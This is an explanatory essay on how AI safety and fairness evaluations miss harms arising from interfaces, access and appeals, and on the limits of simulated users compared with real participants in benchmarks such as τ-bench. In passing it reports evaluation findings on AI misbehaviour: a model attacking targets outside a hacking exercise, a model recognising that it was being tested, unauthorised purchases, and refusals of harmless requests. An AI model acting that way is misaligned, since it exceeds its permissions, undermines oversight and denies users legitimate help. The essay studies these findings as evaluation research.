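In a 2024 review of interface design, Ibrahim and colleagues noted that fairness audits and safety benchmarks leave out the interface through which most people use a system. Fairness audits change a system's inputs and compare its outputs, while safety benchmarks check what a model generates. But the interface can change the effect of the same output. Some scholars have suggested, for example, that TikTok's vertical video format makes bad recommendations less noticeable.

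*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much larger survey of published evaluations of AI's effects on society. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. It scores how much detail each gave on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

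Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers selected sources. They searched for outside papers on each topic but scored developers' reports on all seven topics, including topics a report didn't cover. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, so a bad test with a thorough description could score 3.

Only two of the seven topics come close to interaction-channel harm. "Disparate performance" concerns whether a model works worse for some groups. "Financial costs" covers what a developer spends to train and run a model, not what users pay for access. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as inequality and loss of trust, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. Their survey therefore can't show how often developers check whether people can access a product, use it and appeal its decisions, and it would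 be wrong to cite it as proof that no developer does.

The survey is more useful for explaining why developers test some things and neglect others. One of ten interviewees from organisations that build models said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Offensive content got the most attention in the reports, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. Being unable to open a chatbot is harder to publicise than being insulted by one, which a user can show in a screenshot.

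### What current system cards report

A system card or model card describes how a developer tested a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is very detailed, but its sections on everyday safety, health, factual errors and account enforcement include no results by disability or dialect, and none on how people fare when they appeal.

The main user group OpenAI tests separately is people under 18. It scores how well the model follows stricter rules for teenagers in six areas, such as self-harm and age-restricted goods, and reports improvement in all six. These scores measure what the model does once it treats someone as a teenager. The section doesn't report how many adults the company wrongly classifies as teenagers, or what useful information teenagers fail to get.

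The health results do account for the burden that long answers place on the reader. Long answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On its test for clinicians, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

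However, the penalty is the same for every reader. An answer of that length is about 530 words, and a speech synthesiser would take about three minutes to read it aloud at 180 words a minute. A sighted clinician could find the important sentence in a few seconds. An experienced screen reader user would set a faster speed but would still have to listen for it.

OpenAI also describes decisions that its software makes about users. A monitoring system checks for signs that Astra is doing something the user didn't ask for, and can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue. Some conversations can't be resumed, and an explanation isn't always available, partly because OpenAI has promised not to keep certain customers' data. The description doesn't give the number of conversations that the system stopped by mistake.

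The company may also limit, suspend or ban accounts that seem dangerous. It calls this "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable work by people who defend computer networks, so it lets them apply for trusted access. It also lets developers label their individual users, so that it can act against one person instead of blocking everyone who uses the developer's product. These are sensible ways to reduce mistakes, but the section gives no figures for how many innocent users lost their accounts or got them back.

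Model cards also cover only part of what a user deals with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) says its cards are meant to provide essential information on models, including known limitations and safety performance. But Google publishes the faults that affect screen reader users of the Gemini app in a separate conformance report. To find out how many blind people get a correct answer from Gemini, someone would have to combine a test of a model with a test of a web app, and the two don't share a sample of users.

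### Widening the set of prompts

Developers could catch many more of these harms with output evaluations alone. They could write versions of each question that use different dialects and languages, come from people with different backgrounds, or omit an important fact. They could also add harmless requests that sound dangerous. Twelve versions of 200 questions make 2,400 prompts, which a developer could easily run on every new model. The MIT experiment with user biographies found large differences this way without recruiting any users.

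Tests for excessive refusal already work well. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model refused unnecessarily more often than its predecessor on coding tests related to cybersecurity.

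An output evaluation can even measure what people lose when they don't qualify for a restricted service. OpenAI tested Astra on the same cybersecurity tasks with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. On tasks that required writing a program to show that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders without approval therefore lose nearly all of this help.

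These examples show that output evaluations can detect some interaction-channel harms. But the Daybreak comparison measures the loss per task, not how many defenders lack access. Tests that vary the prompt also cover only messages that reach the model. A tester could count each excluded person as a zero. If 300 of 1,000 people were excluded and the other 700 had a 90% success rate, the average would be 63%. But the tester would have to get the number of excluded people from a source other than the model.

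Averages can also hide what the varied prompts reveal. If a model scores 92% on each of eleven versions and 50% on the twelfth, its average is 88.5%, which looks like a slight weakness. Readers can see the failure only if the developer thought to test the twelfth version and published the result for each version.

### Leaving it to auditors and regulators

A crash test measures what happens to people inside a car. Few would criticise it for leaving out the car's price or whether a wheelchair user can get in, because other specialists deal with those questions. By the same reasoning, accessibility experts should test chat windows, regulators should enforce consumer law, and model evaluators should concentrate on models. Evaluators generally have no training in screen readers and no power to fine anyone, so if they tried to cover everything, they would probably do much of it badly.

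This is a good argument about who should do the work, but the specialists' rules currently leave gaps. European accessibility law may not cover conversations with chatbots, New York's hiring audits leave out disability, and California's right to a human agent does not apply to free services. Legislators could close these gaps without any change to model evaluations.

Responsibility for a loss is harder to assign when the loss arises only from the combination of a model and an interface. In the AskEase experiment, ordinary chatbots tended to tell screen reader users to click on things. A grader with an answer key would mark those instructions correct, because they work for a sighted person. An auditor could also pass the chat page, because the screen reader reads the instructions aloud perfectly, even though the user can't follow them. Adding "I use a screen reader" to the test prompts would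 catch this problem, but few participants mentioned that they used one.

Crash tests can leave out a car's price partly because buyers see it before they pay. A company that publishes a model's accuracy but nothing about who can access it gives buyers no such warning. Evaluators should therefore state that their score applies only to people who can sign in, though they don't need to test the sign-in page themselves.

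### Waiting for better models

One could reasonably argue that AI progress will make these measurements unnecessary. AI already describes images for blind people and guides screen reader users through unfamiliar programs. A better assistant might operate any program for someone, understand unusual speech, ask about symptoms they left out and write a good appeal letter. Barriers that accessibility experts spent decades reducing could then disappear within a few years, even if no one had counted the people they excluded.

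Some of this is likely, especially for people who phrase questions badly or struggle with a complicated program. But the assistant can help only people who can reach it. In the example with 1,000 people, raising accuracy from 90% to 100% would help 70 more people. Letting in the 300 who are shut out would help 270 more, even with accuracy still at 90%, if they did as well as the others. If only 70% of them succeeded, like the newcomers in the earlier table, it would still help 210.

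More capable models can also lead companies to add barriers. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so it strengthened its safeguards. Astra refuses a wider range of security questions from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. People who want the fuller version have to apply, and individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security. The danger may well justify these restrictions, but a stronger model has made access harder for this group to get.

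Better models won't give anyone the authority to refund a charge or overturn a refusal. The claim that they will close the gap at the other steps is a forecast, and testing it requires recording who gets access and what they achieve with each new model.

### Whether this is a task for alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Many worry about systems that deceive people, escape control or help someone cause a catastrophe. On this view, an unlabelled button is an ordinary software fault that engineers already know how to fix. A catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who can't use a chatbot, and might be impossible to undo.

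Evaluators have little time for such work. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Spending an hour of those three days on screen readers would have been a poor use of the time.

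The main question is whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and hours, and mostly they seem not to. The accessibility experts who tested chatbots for Leporini and colleagues would not otherwise have been testing Astra for deception. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they lacked staff and good methods, but also lacked any commercial or legal reason to run the evaluations. They were discussing topics such as bias and energy use, so the same may not hold for accessibility. If it does, cancelling accessibility tests would save a company money without making its models any better aligned.

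OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38% of the time without this policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. An approval request protects only a user who can perceive it, understand it and refuse. If a screen reader doesn't announce the request, or reads out the "approve" button without the amount, the user loses that protection even though the model has behaved correctly.

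Some of the harms in earlier sections also come from the model's behaviour. A model that gives home-care advice without asking about a dangerous symptom, or refuses a harmless question because the user left school early, isn't doing what its developer or user wants. Alignment researchers are well placed to work on these failures. But they have no special expertise in prices, CAPTCHAs, call centre staffing or the powers of an appeals tribunal, so product teams and governments should handle those.

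Alignment researchers can therefore reasonably put catastrophic risks first, but a company should not use their priorities as an excuse for not testing its product with disabled customers. Nor should it describe a model as safe and beneficial for everyone based on tests that include only messages.

### Which harms an output evaluation can catch

These ratings assume a well-designed output evaluation, with varied prompts and separate results for each version. "Invisible" means no set of prompts would reveal the harm.

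| Harm | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a legitimate request | Caught | Harmless prompts that sound risky reveal it |
| The model answers worse because of a user's dialect, language or stated background | Caught | Versions of the same question reveal the difference, if the tester thinks to include them |
| A language costs more to use | Partly caught | Counting tokens gives the extra cost, but not who gives up because of it |
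| A company keeps a more useful version for approved users | Partly caught | Testing both versions gives the loss per task, but not how many people bear it |
| Price, a country block or an identity check keeps someone out | Invisible | The person sends no prompt |
| A screen reader skips the reply, or a button doesn't work | Invisible | The tester bypasses the interface |
| A voice assistant mishears or interrupts someone | Partly caught | Recordings reveal errors for the kinds of speech they include, but typed prompts reveal none |
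| A user leaves out an important fact | Partly caught | Incomplete prompts show whether the model asks for it, but not whether a person would answer |
| A user ignores or misapplies a good reply | Invisible | Scoring stops at the reply |
| A customer can't get past a chatbot to a person | Partly caught | A scripted request shows whether the software passes it on, but not whether anybody picks up |
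| A company closes an innocent user's account | Partly caught | Cases with known answers give the detector's error rate, but not what happens on appeal |
| A decision subject can't get a wrong decision changed | Invisible | An accuracy test can count the wrong decision, but the appeal takes place outside the model |

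## Testing with real people and with simulated users

A human interaction evaluation measures what real people achieve or suffer when they use a system. It can catch failures that don't appear in the model's replies, but researchers have to find, pay and wait for participants. Many developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person in a test conversation.

### How a test with a simulated customer runs

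Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built one of the best-known tests of this kind, τ-bench, at the AI company Sierra. It tests customer service agents, which can look up and change a company's records as well as talk to customers. In one of its 115 retail tasks, a customer in Philadelphia has ordered a desk lamp and wants to swap it for the cheapest one available. The customer wants any price difference put on a gift card and asks how much it will be.

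One language model gets these instructions and plays the customer. The agent gets the shop's policies and tools for using its database, but has to learn from the conversation what the customer wants. If all goes well, the agent finds the order, compares the lamps, states the refund and asks for confirmation. The customer agrees, the agent changes the order and the conversation ends.

A program then compares the shop's database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for the refund amount. The agent fails if it picks the second-cheapest lamp or never mentions the amount.

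Having a model play the customer is more realistic than sending fixed prompts, because the agent has to ask for what it needs. But the result depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and on 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

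### Real customers in the same test

Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. To choose the tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each level, 18 in all. Each participant tried four of them with GPT-4o as the agent, which took about 35 to 40 minutes.

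The researchers recruited about 40 people for each group except speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) aged 55 or over, of whom they found only 22.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
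| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was about 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest, although the 19-point figure depends on those 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant, but with so few people in each country, the study could easily have missed a gap of several points.

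The Standard American English speakers were all white and the AAVE speakers all Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with Standard American English speakers. GPT-4o may have misunderstood the dialect, or the two groups may have passed on different details from the instructions.

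The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people but 40.0% of the simulated ones. A company that tested only with simulated customers would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on customers who get confused. Some of the confusion probably came from role-playing, though, because a participant can misread an instruction about a lamp they never bought, while a real customer usually knows what they ordered.

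### Working out the calibration error

The calibration error in the table measures how badly simulated customers predict the agent's success with people. At each level of difficulty, the researchers took the gap between the two success rates, ignored its sign, and weighted it by the share of human attempts at that level:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of attempts × |human success − simulated success|)

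Two levels from the American results show how the calibration error is calculated. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21.0 points. If the two levels have equal weight, the calibration error is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0, or 25.9 points.

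Comparing averages would hide most of this. The simulated average for the two levels (30%) is close to the human average (34.9%) because the simulation was too pessimistic about one level and too optimistic about the other. Errors also offset each other for speakers of Standard American English across all six levels. Their success rate was 50.6% and the simulated rate was 50%, but the calibration error was 11.7 points.

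That simulated rate is 50% because the researchers picked equal numbers of tasks from each level. It is the right figure to compare with the human results. The rates of 67% to 76% come from all 115 tasks, which are easier on average, so comparing them with the 39.4% for AAVE speakers would increase the gap from about 11 points to up to 37.

Some calibration error would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will be placed in the 0% level. The agent will then succeed with people more often than that level predicts. This inflates the error for every group, so the difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is better evidence than either number alone. Even that difference largely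 reflects the gap in success, since a single simulated rate can't match two groups whose success rates are 11 points apart.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States and tested 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks, which include airline bookings. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

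Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier was asked for a name and postcode, typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across the study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs.

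The researchers combined six kinds of resemblance into an index out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The gap was much smaller on one component, the calibration error. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, compared with a difference of 8.1 points between two batches of participants, much of which could be chance. A simulator may therefore give a fair estimate of the overall success rate even if it sounds nothing like a customer.

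That estimate applies only to the participants the researchers kept. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each person had played the customer well and answered the survey carefully, and dropped anyone it failed. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that one of the researchers had accepted. A filter like this removes people who aren't trying, but it may also remove people who found the instructions or the chat hard to follow, who are the most important participants in a test of interaction-channel harm.

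Participants also disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. A good evaluation would report both the participants' ratings and the database check, because a customer may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, and a database doesn't record how exhausting it was to get the refund.

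Simulated users are particularly bad at imitating people who give up. In τ-bench, they can't decline the goal they were given. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. For the main comparison, Chen cut off 374 of these conversations at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it cooler towards the agent in general, even when it played customers who later bought.

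A test of access has to measure who gives up, so this is a serious weakness. Most simulated users also send their messages directly to the agent and never encounter a sign-in page. *VISTA* (2026) includes simulated users that operate the agent's interface. A developer could go further and restrict a simulated user to keyboard commands and the text that a screen reader would announce. This would quickly reveal an unlabeled button or a reply that the screen reader doesn't announce, but not how many people would put up with these problems.

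### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The easiest way to make simulated users more realistic is to improve the prompt, but the results are mixed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical name and city from each country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

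Another remedy is to train the simulator on messages from real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, such as nutrition and job applications. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Models that only followed a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, praised the chatbot more than people did, and volunteered more about themselves.

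UserLM, a model trained on real messages, wrote only 90 words per conversation but resembled real users much more closely than the prompted models did in most other ways. Matching how often people gave each kind of feedback, such as a complaint or a request to try again, would require relabeling about 7% of UserLM's feedback, compared with 25% to 45% for the prompted models. UserLM was worse than GPT-4o mini at matching how long people continued a conversation, and when it played job applicants, it left out the colleagues and clients whom real applicants mentioned. It had also trained on one of the collections from which the test conversations came, which probably inflated its results.

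Using a mix of models to simulate users makes the simulated users slightly more like real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorted conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with zero meaning no difference. On coding tasks, two sets of real users scored 0.028 when compared with each other, while users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246 and those simulated by GPT-5.4 scored 0.248. Choosing between the two models at random for each conversation lowered the score to 0.226.

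That closes less than a tenth of the gap between simulated and real users. Mixing simulators works only when each does things that the other doesn't. Combining Gemma 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave alike, gave a worse score than Gemma alone. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators resemble each other, so agreement among several of them should give a developer little reassurance. A mixture also can't supply a behaviour that all its simulators lack. On coding tasks, even Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced people's terse, businesslike messages and instead added greetings and thanks.

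It is also hard to tell when a simulator is good enough. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained a very small model on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecoms company. Employees who read its conversations rated them almost as realistic as real ones, but a trained classifier could tell the two apart 97.7% of the time. The conversations were plausible individually but differed as a set from what customers write.

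In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether checks on simulated users can detect faulty ones. They deliberately introduced ten faults, such as making the simulated users approve broken work, drop a requirement or favour one agent. None of four existing sets of checks detected more than six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had also chosen the faults.

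### A test that would catch interaction-channel harm

Studies with real people can miss the same harms. Most of the participants in *Lost in Simulation* came from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and had to download a log of each conversation and upload it to a form. Anyone who couldn't do that was unlikely to end up in the results. A better evaluation also needs to cover what happens before the first message and after the last one.

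Suppose a city wants to replace its housing benefit helpline with an AI assistant. It could draw a random sample of people who may be entitled to the benefit and invite them, by letter and phone as well as online, to test the assistant. It would then recruit extra people from groups likely to have trouble, such as screen reader users, people who stutter and people who speak little English. Disability organisations could help find them.

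The city randomly assigns half of each group to the assistant and half to the existing helpline. Everyone starts where a real applicant would, on their own phone or computer, with any assistive software they normally use. They try to create an account, pass the identity check and apply. The researchers record where each person stops and ask why, but don't help.

The calculation includes everyone assigned to the assistant, even those who never send a message. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Some people will never start because they are busy or have lost interest, but that should happen about as often in the helpline group, so the difference between the groups still measures the assistant's effect.

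Excluding people after they have been assigned to conditions can ruin the comparison. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment that excluded 209 of its 551 participants. Of these, 143 were in the condition without AI support and only 9 were in one of the conditions with it. When exclusions are this uneven, the people who remain in each condition may no longer be alike.

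The city should publish each group's completion rate and highlight the lowest, because an average can hide a small group that mostly fails. But the lowest rate is partly due to chance. If ten groups of 40 people all had a true completion rate of 50%, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 38%. The city should choose the groups in advance, publish the margin of error and test the worst-served group again before drawing conclusions.

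Decision subjects need a longer study. Independent experts would first review a random sample of all refusals to find the wrong ones. Researchers would then follow the wrongly refused applicants for several months and record who understood the reason, who appealed, who won and when the money arrived. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that the city corrected within, say, 90 days. If one refusal in ten is wrong, the experts have to review about 1,000 to find 100 people to follow, so this part of the testing could easily cost more than the rest.

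### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For success rates p₁ and p₂ in two equally large groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Telling 50% from 40% requires n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, which is about 385 people per group, or 770 in total. Telling 90% from 80% takes only about 200 per group, because results vary less near 0% or 100%. Telling 50% from 45%, a five-point gap, takes about 1,560 per group.

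It is harder for the city to test whether switching from the helpline to the assistant hurts one group more than another. The test compares the change in success rate between two groups, and it needs four sets of people because each group is measured with both the helpline and the assistant. If success rates are near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference between the two groups' changes takes about 780 people in each set, or more than 3,100 in total.

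Giving each person several tasks helps, but one person doing four tasks provides less information than four people doing one each, because someone who struggles with one task will often struggle with the next. If the results of two tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 154 people doing four tasks each provide as much information as 385 people doing one each. On the same assumption, comparing two groups of 40 people, like the national groups in *Lost in Simulation*, can reliably reveal only gaps of about 20 points or more.

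Most user studies are smaller still. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a review of studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people. Even with 20 people in each of two groups, a study would need a gap of around 40 percentage points between the groups to detect a difference reliably. Small studies can still find barriers, as when five experts discover that a screen reader skips the reply, but they are poor at measuring how many people those barriers stop. If a group is too rare for one company to recruit hundreds of participants, several companies could pool their results.

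### Cost, speed and privacy

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives practical reasons for using simulated users. Having people play customers is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and a fixed script stops making sense when the agent asks an unexpected question. A simulated user can answer that question, and a developer can rerun the test on every new version of the agent.

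Testing with real people costs more than testing with simulated users, but the difference is not enormous. Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* lists a full run of the retail tasks with GPT-4o at $42.95, or about 37 cents per conversation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret AI explanations, paid 320 participants $6.10 each, or $24.40 an hour. At that hourly rate, the 40-minute sessions in *Lost in Simulation* would cost about $4 per conversation, roughly eleven times the price with simulated users.

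Paying 770 people $6.10 each would come to about $4,700, and paying 3,100 people about $19,000. Staff, recruitment, interpreters and months of following appeals would cost much more. A small charity might not be able to afford this, but a company with millions of users could hardly claim the same. Lack of time is a better reason for not running these tests, since recruiting a few hundred blind or deaf participants could take longer than the gap between two versions of a model.

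Privacy is a harder problem because researchers have to ask about disability, race or language to report results by group, and they may also hold people's medical questions or benefit records. Some people will refuse, perhaps including those who most fear losing a benefit. Researchers can reduce the risk by storing names separately from results, deleting recordings early and never sharing a person's answers with the office that decides their claim.

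Ibrahim and colleagues propose choosing the method to suit the question. Company chat logs show what people actually do and are large enough to contain rare events, but they are private and seldom show what caused an outcome. Controlled studies can establish causes but are more expensive. Simulation suits situations that would be dangerous or wrong to create for real participants, such as a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but it can reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes. Ibrahim and colleagues also want shared protocols and test suites, so that each team doesn't have to build its own system for recruiting people and recording conversations, and safer ways for companies to share data with researchers.

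They designed these proposals for harms that build up over months of use. Two of their principles also apply well to people who never use a system for that long: build the test around what the user is trying to do, and measure what happens to the user as well as what the model writes. They also suggest that once an experiment with people has linked a model's behaviour to a harm, developers can test for that behaviour cheaply. For example, if people reliably give up after the model asks them to rephrase a third time, a developer could count such requests in simulated conversations.

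Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers use simulators for broad comparisons of agents and then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers can also use the results with people to correct the simulated results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On 200 of those tasks, chosen at random, it succeeds 74% of the time with simulated users and 62% with people. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 75% gives an estimate of 63% for people on all 1,000 tasks.

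Each group needs its own correction. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated success rate of 50% needed almost no adjustment for speakers of Standard American English but had to be cut by about 11 points for speakers of AAVE. The correction can also go out of date when the agent changes. It saves money only if simulated users and people tend to fail at the same tasks, and the results from simulated patients in the Oxford trial gave little reason to expect that.

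Simulated users are most useful for finding faults before people encounter them. If an agent can't give a refund to a patient, polite simulated customer who states the order number at once, the developer has found a fault to fix without needing 770 volunteers. If the agent succeeds, that is much weaker evidence that it works, especially for someone who types three words at a time or has to use a screen reader to find the chat window.
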